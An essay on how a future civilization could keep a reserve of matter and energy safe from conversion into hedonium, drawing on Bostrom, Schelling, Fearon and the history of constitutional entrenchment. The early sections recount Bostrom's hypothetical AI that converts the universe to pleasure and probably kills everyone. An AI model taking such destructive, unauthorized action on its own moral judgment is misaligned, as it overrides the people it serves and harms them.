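# How a future civilization could protect reserved matter and energy from later conversion into optimized experience

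## What a reserve is and why a civilization might want one

Hedonium is a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible from given resources. Nobody knows how to make it, but a civilization that spread through space could in principle convert planets, stars and eventually galaxies into it. Some people think this would be the best use of nearly everything there is, while others find the prospect appalling. A civilization that could not settle the argument might convert some of what it controlled and keep the rest as a reserve, which is the share of matter and usable energy it has decided not to convert for now.

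The word "hedonium" comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, whose blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) considered computers that could run the equivalent of an animal's nervous system using much less energy. Shulman called such hardware hedonium if it was built for pleasure and dolorium if it was built for pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "hedonium" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). People sometimes say "utilitronium" instead, but according to the entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, that word can also cover whatever else a theory counts as valuable, such as satisfied preferences. Hedonium is one kind of optimized experience, which is experience that someone mass-produces because one theory of value and consciousness rates it highest. Most of the reasons for wanting a reserve apply to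 all optimized experience.

### What conversion would involve

Bostrom's *Science AMA series* (2014) describes how an AI whose only final goal is pleasure might convert matter into optimized experience. It would first make computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and use it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To save computation, it would then drop memory, sensory perception, language and executive function, keeping little more than the reward circuitry. It would also simulate that circuitry coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, and let many minds share most of the same machinery.

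The AI accepts each saving only because the pleasure survives under its definition of pleasure. If that definition were slightly wrong, a galaxy could end up full of machinery that feels nothing, and the AI would have no reason to notice.

Conversion means rebuilding matter and spending energy to produce optimized experience, in a way that nobody can practically undo. Energy used for computation becomes waste heat, and whatever lived on a dismantled planet is gone. If the resulting hedonium works as its advocates hope, taking it apart would mean ending an enormous number of blissful minds, which a later civilization might well refuse to do even if it regretted making them.

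### The case for doing it

Advocates of conversion argue that happiness is good and nearly all the matter in the universe feels nothing, so turning that matter into happiness would do far more good than anything else anyone could do. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post addressed to effective altruists, proposes that self-replicating probes spread out at nearly the speed of light and convert what they reach. It argues that even slightly raising the chance of this happening outweighs almost every other good cause. The author insists that the proposal is not a joke at utilitarianism's expense.

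A more careful version depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the ordinary ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical essay about what those who care about the long term should prioritize, defines a claim it calls "Extremity of the Best". Among the uses of resources that the future is likely to contain and that have positive value, the claim compares those at least 90% as efficient as the very best with the rest. It is true if the rest produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the top group.

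If only pleasure and pain matter, optimized experience might be worth far more than ordinary life, but the evidence is mixed. Some people report experiences that seem to them worth years of ordinary life, and in one survey over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Evolution also gives some reason to think that human joy falls well short of what is possible. An animal can lose all its reproductive prospects in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so natural selection favored a capacity for extreme pain over one for extreme joy. A designed mind need not have this imbalance. On the other side, the felt strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. People also seem unwilling to gamble a good decade for a one-in-a-thousand chance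 of a perfect one. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism, which seems right, but being agnostic about whether optimized experience is a thousand times better leaves a real chance that declining to convert matter and energy into it would forgo nearly all the value they could produce.

### Why hold anything back

Whether conversion is a good use of resources depends on which theory of value is correct. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection of essays on what would make the future go well, sets out three accounts of wellbeing, on which it consists of good experiences, also includes things like knowledge and friendship, or consists of getting what one wants. Today these accounts have much the same practical implications, because money, health and education promote wellbeing on all three. For a civilization that can design minds to order, the implications would be very different.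 A future of "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth could be close to perfect on the experience view but could lose almost everything of value on the view that includes knowledge and friendship. If diversity of life matters in itself, a universe of identical lives would also be a disaster, even if each life were perfect. But if experience is all that counts, a civilization devoted to knowledge and friendship wastes resources that could have supported far more happiness.

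Converting matter into optimized experience is also a bet on a theory of consciousness. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a June 2026 essay, points out that nobody has drawn up a blueprint for hedonium. Its author gives about a 60% chance to illusionism, the view that experiences are real but have no private inner essence beyond what the brain is doing. If illusionism is right, pleasure is a certain kind of physical process, and science can find out which. If it is wrong, builders may have to copy the brain activity that accompanies pleasure in humans and hope that the copy is conscious.

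"As much pleasure as possible per joule" also assumes that pleasure comes in amounts that can be added up, and the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone has made sense of this. One standard proposal defines a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a subject can notice. A machine built to maximize such differences might score very high without having what most people would recognize as a wonderful time.

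None of this shows that conversion is wrong. It shows that a civilization might be wrong about it, and some arithmetic brings out what that is worth. Let *p* be the probability that conversion is the best use of resources, *V* the value it yields if so, and *W* the value of the best alternative if not. Assume that a mistaken conversion is worth nothing, that a civilization which waits will learn the right answer, and that waiting costs a fraction *c* of whatever it could have achieved. Converting now is worth *pV*. Waiting is worth (1 − *c*)(*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*). Waiting therefore wins when

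*c* / (1 − *c*) < (1 − *p*)*W* / *pV*.

A civilization that is 90% sure conversion is right, with equal stakes either way, should wait as long as the delay loses less than a tenth of the total value. But if the value at stake when conversion is right (*V*) is a thousand times the value at stake when it is wrong (*W*), the civilization should wait only if the delay loses less than about one part in nine thousand. Any delay loses some value, if only because stars burn down in the meantime. So the case for waiting is strong for people who think the stakes are comparable, but fragile for people who think the best experiences are far more valuable than anything else. It also rests on the generous assumption that waiting will deliver the right answer.

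If value rises in strict proportion to resources, then whatever is right for one galaxy is right for all of them, and a civilization does best by either converting everything or waiting to convert any of it. It would need some further reason to convert only part. Different groups might own different parts, extra hedonium might be worth less once there is a great deal of it, or people might refuse to commit everything to whichever theory yields the highest estimate of value.

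### Bostrom's preserve

The one well-known argument about a reserve of this kind is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that is instructed to do whatever is morally right and discovers that this means maximizing pleasure over suffering. It converts the accessible universe to that end and probably kills everyone, since running human minds is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI gets almost everything but leaves a small preserve, say the Milky Way. Humans, animals and their descendants could flourish there for billions of years, while a hundred billion other galaxies would still go to pleasure, so only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure would be lost.

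The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this reasoning in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the choice between the two plans affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to whether the choice is right. Within the Milky Way, the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ happier ones. He compares pointing to the hedonium elsewhere to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and objects only to calling it "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

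If value simply adds up, Häggström is right. The replies that work either deny that it does or raise a different consideration. One reader in Katja Grace's online reading group *Superintelligence 24* (2015) made several of them: doubt about morality may remain even after the AI has thought hard; the universe may be infinite, in which case no finite addition counts; and people may be more likely to build a safe AI if they can expect some room in the future it creates. The first reply is closest to the reason for a reserve given above, but it departs from Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI has already found the moral truth and the preserve exists for our sake.

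Some advocates of conversion also want a reserve. The post that called for a hedonium shockwave proposes sparing every solar system that contains life, partly to calm fears and partly as a "hedge" in case existence has some point beyond happiness. One reader replied that they would not give up 99.9999% of the universe on those terms because they wanted much of it for art and varied conscious lives, but they were happy to let advocates convert their own share.

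### One eighth of the solar system

In the space ethics paper *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) argue that humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the other seven eighths alone. They worry that humanity could run out of resources, and their argument doesn't involve hedonium.

Their reasoning depends on exponential growth. At 3.5% a year, roughly the historical rate for iron, use doubles every 20 years. Starting from today's iron production, a space economy growing at that rate would reach the one-eighth mark after about 400 years. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is, on their estimate, more than a million times all the known reserves on Earth. But three more doublings take use from one eighth to a quarter, a half and then everything, so the remaining seven eighths last only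 60 years. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but it would add only about another 60 years.

Elvis and Milligan argue for setting limits early because they are easier to agree on in principle, before anyone has much to lose from them. Later, industries will have investments to protect, and fewer opportunities will remain. Elvis and Milligan also considered stricter limits, such as one sixteenth, but rejected them because small errors in the assumed growth rate would make the warning unreliable.

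The political point applies well to conversion, since a reserve is easiest to set up before anyone has built the machinery to use it. The timing applies less well. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilization spreading between the stars cannot keep doubling its territory every 20 years. The volume inside a frontier that expands at constant speed grows with the cube of time, so the warning at one eighth of the final volume would come halfway through the expansion.

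### Three kinds of reserve

An *untouched reserve* is one that nobody uses as a resource. Elvis and Milligan's wilderness is an example, though their deliberately "thin" notion of wilderness permits visitors and some human impact. *Better Futures* mentions some environmentalist and suffering-focused moral views on which most of the cosmos should stay a nature preserve forever. It also mentions views on which this would waste most of the cosmos's possible value.

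An *inhabited reserve* is one where people live and use the matter and energy for ordinary purposes, but never for conversion. Bostrom's Milky Way is an example. An inhabited reserve is probably harder to police than a wilderness, where any mining breaks the rule, because its society may legitimately run vast numbers of digital minds. Someone would have to decide at what point a very happy, very simple, much-copied mind becomes hedonium.

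A *held reserve* is kept until a later decision about its use. One reader of ozymandias's short story *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* thought a universe of optimized experience clearly better, but opposed forcing it on anyone and wanted humanity to postpone the question until it knew far more. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and major treaties that expire unless governments renew them. A held reserve is the kind that best fits the argument from uncertainty. It is also the most vulnerable, because it needs a process for releasing the resources, and anyone who wants them will try to control that process.

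### Making the decision last

Whatever its kind, a reserve has to outlast the people who set it up. The danger is a *converting faction*, any later group that is confident conversion is right and wants to convert the reserve. The faction may come from outside, or the guardians may become one through *value drift*, a gradual, unplanned change in what a population, institution or AI system cares about. It seeks *capture*, which means control of the reserve, or of the body that guards it, in violation of the founders' terms.

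The founders would respond with a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it later will be impossible or not worthwhile. They could use *entrenchment*, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or formally unchangeable. They could also use an *enforcer AI*, a system tasked with preventing others from breaking a stated rule. Geography may help if space has *defence dominance*, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

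Bostrom's preserve is meant to last for billions of years, and very small risks add up over such periods. The *hazard rate* of a protection is the chance per year that it fails, given that it has held so far. If that rate stays at one in a thousand, which would be excellent for a human institution, the protection will more likely than not fail within about 700 years, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is roughly one in 22,000.

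A reserve should be protected from conversion but remain open to *legitimate revision*, a change to its terms by people entitled to make it, through a process that nobody has captured or manipulated. The obvious way to protect it is *lock-in*, an event after which some feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before. But conversion is also a lock-in, and a reserve that nobody can ever reopen would replace one irreversible choice with another. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes people who foresee that a sound moral argument would change their minds, and who therefore bind their resources to the original purpose so that no argument can redirect them. A badly designed reserve would prevent revision in the same way, even when there were good reasons for it.

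Very little writing directly addresses how to protect a reserve from conversion. Bostrom's passage proposes the preserve but does not discuss how to defend it, and the replies are mostly about whether the preserve is morally permissible. Work on lock-in, space governance and constitutions covers protection in more detail, but was generally written for other purposes. Elvis and Milligan do consider who would administer their limit. They doubt that any central authority could control the entire solar system in the long run, and prefer continuing negotiation among many stakeholders.

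## Why later powers would be tempted to take the reserve

The founders of a reserve want to control what others do with it long after losing power themselves. A faction that favors conversion and governs a million years later may think it seriously wrong to leave the reserve alone, and may be strong enough to convert it. The founders can make promises, but they have no obvious way to make their successors keep them.

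### Promises with nobody to enforce them

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described commitment as deliberately and irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom to choose. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to believe he won't go above $16,000.

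The bet works because a court would make the buyer pay, but a civilization's rulers usually have nobody above them to enforce their promises. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him is not subject to law, since "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) compares this problem to the old riddle about whether God can make a stone that He cannot lift.

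Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president or a large majority would obey a constitutional rule that blocked something they badly wanted. Lawyers' frequent answer, that courts enforce the rules, leaves unexplained why people with armies listen to judges. Levinson thinks political institutions can become hard to dislodge, and powerful people obey constitutions much of the time, but he argues that writing a rule down doesn't explain why powerful people obey it. Founders of a reserve who appoint a guardian body face the same problem, because later rulers would need some reason to respect the guardians.

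### Promises that fail although nobody's values change

Value drift is the most obvious reason to expect successors to break a promise, but successors who share the founders' values exactly may break it too. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that at each moment does whatever is best from then on can end up worse off, by its own standards, than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would pay for dams and levees if people did. If it announces that it will build no defences, people know it will change its mind once they have moved in, so they build there anyway and the government builds the dams.

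Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, everyone would gain if anybody could copy it freely, but inventors who expected this would invent less. Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do earlier.

Suppose the founders announce that the guardians will dismantle any hedonium they find inside the reserve. Once the hedonium exists, guardians who are unsure about its value may well refuse to destroy it. A faction that foresees this will build first and argue afterwards, so the guardians need to stop construction before it starts. Kydland and Prescott described a similar problem in economic policy. A government that threatens to let houses on a flood plain flood may relent once they are built, so it would do better to ban building there.

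The patent example also applies to the reserve. Rival groups might agree to a reserve to avoid fighting while they settle the galaxy. Once they have settled it and the danger of war has passed, the reserve has served that purpose. A government that looks only at the future will then see it as a way of giving up a lot of matter and energy to reward people for something they have already done.

### Promises that fail because power shifts

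In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon considers two states that know each other's strength and motives perfectly, one of which is growing stronger. Both would prefer a settlement to a war, but the growing state cannot commit to not demanding more later, when it will be better able to get it. The other state may therefore attack while it still can, to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not fear invasion.

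*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that several apparently different causes of war work this way, and that peace fails when the shift in power is large and fast enough compared with what fighting would destroy. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. In a simple version of the model, if both sides are patient enough, peace fails when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough.

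An untouched reserve could produce a shift like this by itself. A faction that develops its seven eighths of a solar system gets stronger, while the reserved eighth stays undeveloped. The guardians may be at their strongest on the day the reserve begins, and may be tempted to attack the faction before it outgrows them. New technology could shift power much faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon mentions one way to avoid war, which is for the growing side to limit or give away some of its new strength.

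People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but this may not protect a reserve. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim will be dead. A converted reserve is also gone for good, so any punishment would have to come from someone else who still had something to withhold.

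### Six ways to lose a reserve

The most dramatic way to lose a reserve is seizure. A reserve of matter and usable energy would be a source of military power, so giving up part of it would weaken the defender in the next dispute. Powell uses Czechoslovakia as an example of this kind of territory. In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take its borderlands, hoping this would satisfy him, and within six months German troops had occupied Prague.

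A faction with enough votes can lawfully repeal the reserve's protection. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a law blog post, gives the example of a statute naming a town the "permanent capital". A later legislature can still move the capital, because the US Supreme Court held in 1853 that no legislature can take away its successors' powers by its own act. Posner and Vermeule say in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that the Court treats this principle as a constitutional axiom. A later legislature could likewise repeal a statute that declares a reserve permanent. A constitution is harder to change, but people amend and replace constitutions too.

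The reserve can be bought whenever somebody has the power to release it. Schelling notes that the seller in his story could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A faction that wanted to convert the reserve could likewise offer the guardians a thousandth of it in return for the rest, which would make the guardians extremely rich and leave the faction with nearly all of the reserve. Schelling suggests making bets with so many people that nobody could afford to negotiate with them all. He also imagines firms that specialize in holding such commitments and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated one.

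A later power could reinterpret the promise, keeping its words but changing what they permit. Schelling calls this casuistry and gives the example of a commitment to "proportionate contributions", a phrase with several meanings. If nobody can tell whether a party has kept its word, the commitment loses much of its force. If a charter forbids hedonium but allows ordinary life, a later power could argue that a trillion copies of one contented gardener count as ordinary life.

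Piecemeal erosion works because no single step gives the guardians a good enough reason to respond. Schelling notes that if the only threatened punishment is a large one, an opponent can proceed in steps too small to trigger it. A faction that took 1% of the remaining reserve every century would have half of it in about 7,000 years. Schelling's remedy is to threaten a small penalty for each step, such as each pace a man takes towards a dog he wants to kick. But resisting small demands can lead to war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the result was a war that, according to Fearon, both sides had clearly wanted to avoid.

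A reserve can be lost through neglect even if it has no enemies. *Survival Strategies* (2008), an essay on how things last for very long periods, considers important data stored on several hard drives, each with some chance of failing every year. If there are three drives, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year, and somebody replaces the dead ones every year, the data has about a 99% chance of lasting a century. If nobody replaces them, the chance is about 2%. A reserve needs people to watch its boundary, keep its records and remember what it is for, and after a million uneventful years they may wonder why they should continue. Powell makes a related point about war, that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it.

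### When an attempt is worth making

How tempted a faction is to take the reserve depends on what it could gain and what it would lose by failing. Suppose the reserve is a share *s* of all resources and the faction holds the rest, 1 − *s*. Suppose also that the faction values resources linearly, so twice as much is twice as good. An attempt to take the reserve succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the faction loses a fraction *L* of what it had.

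A faction that does nothing keeps 1 − *s*. One that makes the attempt has everything if it succeeds and (1 − *L*)(1 − *s*) if it fails. On average the attempt is therefore worth *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *L*)(1 − *s*), which is more than 1 − *s* when

*q* > *L*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *L*(1 − *s*)).

The top of the fraction is what the faction could lose, and the bottom is that loss plus what it could gain. The table shows the chance of success above which the faction would gain, on average, from an attempt.

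| Size of the reserve | Faction risks everything | Faction risks 10% | Faction risks 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 87.5% | 41% | 6.5% |
| Seven eighths | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| One galaxy in 100 billion | all but 1 in 100 billion | all but 1 in 10 billion | all but 1 in a billion |

If the faction has to stake everything, the formula reduces to *q* > 1 − *s*, and a small reserve is very safe. A faction that values resources linearly should not gamble 100 billion galaxies for one more unless success is practically certain. A reserve of seven eighths, the share that Elvis and Milligan want to leave as wilderness, is much less safe, because a faction confined to the other eighth should gamble whenever its chance of success exceeds one in eight.

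Powell's model uses a closely related formula. A state prefers war to the status quo when *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than the share it already holds, where *p* is its chance of winning and *d* is again the fraction that the war destroys. For a faction outside a reserve, that share is 1 − *s*. If *d* is larger than *s*, the faction never prefers war, even if it is certain to win. For example, an all-out war for one eighth of the solar system makes no sense if it would destroy more than an eighth of the whole.

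But few attempts put everything at risk. A faction that risks 1% of its holdings to take a reserve of one eighth of all resources needs only a 6.5% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Bostrom's preserve, the Milky Way, is no safer if a faction can try to take it with a fleet that uses a ten-thousandth of a galaxy's resources. The faction would then need only about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

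A faction that fails can try again. If one group tries each century, with a 6.5% chance of success each time, the reserve will more likely than not be gone within 1,100 years.

Lawful attempts to take the reserve usually risk the least. A party that campaigns for repeal and loses the vote loses only what it spent on the campaign. A lawyer who proposes a new reading of the charter and loses the case can propose another one the next year. If such an attempt uses a ten-thousandth of what the faction owns, it is worth making for a one-eighth reserve when the chance of success is better than about 1 in 1,400. If it uses nothing, any chance of success is enough. So the guardians should probably worry less about a great war than about courts, committees, budget meetings and the appointment of their own successors. They can't simply make these routes harder for everybody, because people with good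 reasons to change the reserve's terms would need them too.

Real factions tend to be less calculating than the formula assumes. Attackers act on their own estimate of *q*, which may be much too high. Defenders may also overrate their ability to deter. Fearon writes that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan and that Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about fifty-fifty, and Japan attacked. Russia had underestimated Japan partly because the Japanese kept their military strengths secret. Guardians who hide their defences likewise risk failing to deter an attack.

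A faction's willingness to gamble on taking the reserve by force also depends on how much of its own property it has converted. Matter arranged for pleasure (hedonium) can't also be used to build weapons, so the faction has reason to attack before converting what it owns. But its enemies may be unwilling to dismantle hedonium once it exists. A faction that has already converted most of its property may therefore have little left that anyone would take, which makes *L* small and the gamble more attractive.

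### How small the yearly risk has to be

If a protection has a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that it survives for *T* years is exp(−*hT*). For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, *h* can be at most about 1 in 10 billion per year. It is hard to imagine how anyone could test whether an institution's hazard rate is that low, let alone make it that low.

The half-life of a protection, the time by which it has an even chance of having failed, can also make it seem safer than it is. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the constant-hazard model to AI agents, which are more likely to fail at longer tasks. Under this model, success is 80% likely over about a third of the half-life, 90% likely over less than a sixth, and 99% likely over about 1/69. So an institution with a half-life of 700 years has a 90% chance of lasting about 105 years and a 99%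 chance of lasting about 10.

A protection with a constant hazard is certain to fail eventually, however small the hazard, but this need not be true if the hazard keeps falling. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of the limits to human lifespan, gives the general condition: if the total hazard over all future time is finite, there is a positive chance of never failing. *Survival Strategies* gives an example in which the risk shrinks so quickly that the total over an infinite future equals only two and a half years of risk at the original level. If that level were 1% a year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 97.5%.

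The fall need not be that steep. Suppose the hazard after *t* years is *h*₀/(1 + *t*/*k*)², where *h*₀ is the initial hazard and *k* sets how quickly it declines. The total hazard over all time is then *h*₀ times *k*. If *h*₀ is 1% a year and *k* is 10 years, the total is 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Half the total hazard comes in the first ten years and nine tenths in the first ninety. The annual hazard is 1 in 10,000 after 90 years and about one in a million after a thousand.

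But the hazard has to fall fast enough. If it is *h*₀/(1 + *t*/*k*), without the square, the total hazard over time grows without limit. With the same starting numbers, the reserve then has about a 16% chance of lasting a billion years and is still certain to fail eventually.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes one way the hazard might fall like this. He imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will hold power for another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. They never need a plan that would work for a million years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks somebody might already be able to achieve it.

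His example doesn't give the chance of failure in each period, which matters a great deal. Suppose it is always 5%. Reaching a billion years takes 27 periods, since each is twice as long as the last, and the chance of surviving them all is about 25%. That is far better than a constant hazard would allow, but the chance still shrinks towards zero as more periods pass. If the chance of failure also halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, the leaders have about a 90% chance of never losing power. This is almost exactly the inverse-square formula above, with a starting hazard of 1% a year and a *k* of 10 years. Guardians therefore have to make each period safer than the last, as well as longer.

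MacAskill gives several reasons to think future rulers could manage this. Rulers who live indefinitely wouldn't have to hand over power, and others could design successors who share their values. A civilization that has already discovered nearly everything would face few upheavals from new technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) offer an economic reason, though their subject is the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They argue that technological progress can reduce such risks by bringing safety technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

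A reserve is also in danger from people who want to take it. Unlike an asteroid, a faction that wants to convert the reserve can get richer and learn from failed attempts. Longer lives and loyal successors would help the faction as much as they would help the guardians. MacAskill observes that people who care about their values have a strong motive to entrench them, because letting an opposing ideology take over can seem reckless. The guardians and the faction could each reason this way about the other.

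Some dangers may also remain no matter how much anyone prepares. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated our civilization would have to compete with expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. If such threats meant that the yearly risk of losing the reserve never fell below one in a billion, a reserve that otherwise had a 90% chance of lasting forever would have about a one in three chance of lasting a billion years.

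A civilization could protect its reserve for ten years at a time and decide at the end of each term whether to renew. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests a similar approach to AI development, in which a leading country might pause for a month, use the time to think, and then decide whether to extend the pause. Ten-year terms would let each generation decide with the knowledge available to it, without binding people a million years away. But each renewal would also give any faction that wants to convert the reserve a chance to end its protection. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing, the reserve would probably be gone within 140 years.

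## Constitutional entrenchment

Founders who do not want the reserve to need renewal every ten years would probably start by writing it into a constitution. Since the 1770s, drafters have often made some parts of a constitution harder to change than the rest. Presidents, legislatures and courts have found ways around these rules throughout that time, so there is much evidence about how well they work.

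### From supermajorities to unamendable clauses

The mildest device is a supermajority requirement. According to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014), the most common threshold for passing an amendment in the legislature is two thirds, which allows any group with slightly more than a third of the seats to block a change. This would stop a moderately popular faction from opening the reserve, but it would not protect the reserve once value drift had led most people to share the faction's view.

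Requiring two votes with an election in between guards against passing enthusiasms. Under Norway's constitution of 1814, a proposed amendment had to be published in print, and only a parliament chosen at a later general election could adopt it, by a two-thirds vote. Voters therefore knew about the proposal when they chose the people who would decide on it. El Salvador also required two successive legislatures to agree, but its rule allowed the first vote to take place after the election. International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024) records that the country held its election on 4 February 2024, the outgoing assembly approved an amendment on 29 April, and the new assembly took office on 2 May.

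Ratification by separate units requires an amendment to win approval in many places. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the states can call for a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states, 38 out of 50, must then ratify it, so any 13 can block it. At the 2020 census, the 13 least populous states had 14.6 million people, about 4.4% of the population of the 50 states. But the 38 least populous states have only about 40% of the population, and in principle they could ratify an amendment that the other 60% opposed. How well separate units protect the reserve therefore depends on where the faction's supporters will live, which the founders can only guess.

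Article V gives one rule stronger protection, providing that no state, "without its Consent, shall be deprived of its equal Suffrage in the ...". Wyoming has two senators, the same number as California, which has 68 times as many people. The other 49 states cannot take one away unless Wyoming agrees. The people of an inhabited reserve could hold such a veto. An untouched reserve has no inhabitants who could refuse, so its founders would have to give the veto to a guardian, and a faction seeking to convert the reserve would then only have to win over the guardian. A veto can also cover too little. Wyoming might keep both its senators while an amendment moved the Senate's powers to the House. Similarly, a veto over a reserve's boundary would give little protection if outsiders could cut off the energy the reserve depended on.

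The strongest protection is a clause that nobody may lawfully amend. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law makes amendments "inadmissible" if they affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in lawmaking, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Its drafters in 1949 knew that supermajority requirements could fail, because in 1933 the Reichstag had voted by more than two thirds to let Hitler's government legislate. Such clauses have since become common. Roznai (2014), in *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, found them in about 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and more than half of those adopted since.

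Unamendable clauses are popular, but that does not show that they last. In 1776 Delaware made its declaration of rights, its two-chamber legislature and even its own name unamendable, and in 1777 Georgia made annual elections an "unalterable rule". Delaware replaced its constitution after 16 years and Georgia after 12. The Danish King's Law of 1665, which set up an absolute monarchy for "everlasting time", lasted 184 years.

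### Ways round the rules

A faction that cannot meet the threshold for opening the reserve may be able to change the threshold first. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that using an amendment clause to change itself is logically odd. Suppose the clause allows changes only by procedure P, and legislators use P to replace it with a clause that allows changes only by procedure Q. The new clause gets its authority from the old one but also contradicts it, and no valid inference has a conclusion that contradicts its premise. Yet legislatures do amend amendment clauses, and officials accept the results. Ross concluded that the constitution must rest on an unwritten rule, roughly that people should obey the authority the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor. Other philosophers answer that there is no contradiction if the old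 clause was valid only until somebody changed it.

Whoever controls the amendment procedure can replace it with an easier one, so the founders need to protect that procedure at least as strongly as the reserve. Few constitutional drafters have done this. Article V of the US Constitution protects each state's equal suffrage in the Senate but does not expressly forbid repealing that protection, and lawyers still argue about whether 38 states could repeal it and then take away one of Wyoming's senators.

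El Salvador's recent history shows how the tricks combine. The constitution of 1983 had six separate provisions against presidents who stayed on. One stripped citizens of their political rights if they promoted re-election, another declared that a violation "compels insurrection", and a third made the rules on presidential alternation unamendable. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, describes what happened to them:

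- On 1 May 2021 the assembly dismissed every judge of the constitutional court and appointed replacements the same day, ignoring the selection procedure.
- In September 2021 the new judges ruled that the ban on re-election applied to the previous president but not to the sitting one, Nayib Bukele, who then won a second term.
- In April 2024 and January 2025 two successive assemblies changed the amendment rule so that a single assembly could amend the constitution.
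- On 31 July 2025 the assembly used the new rule to allow indefinite re-election. The process took three hours and 47 minutes.

The rewritten amendment rule still banned changes to the re-election provisions, but the assembly changed them anyway. The higher threshold didn't help either, because the government had 57 of the 60 votes. The old procedure needed a simple majority in the first assembly and two thirds in the second, while the new one, according to Dinero's *Amendments to the Constitution approved in a single legislative period*, needs three quarters of one assembly, or 45 votes.

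El Salvador is an extreme case, but attempts of this kind are common. Presidential term limits are a good test of entrenchment because they deny powerful people something they badly want. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2019) tracked 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two thirds of those succeeded, according to the researchers' summary in Democracy Chronicles, *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*. Term limits therefore failed about two times in nine, and at that rate a limit would have roughly an 8% chance of surviving ten such presidents. Most of those who stayed on amended the constitution, and some replaced it, as *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* notes.

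Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to comply with a term limit that makes them leave office temporarily than with one that bars them for life, because they can still hope to return. Similarly, a faction might tolerate a ban on conversion that will eventually come up for review but fight a permanent ban.

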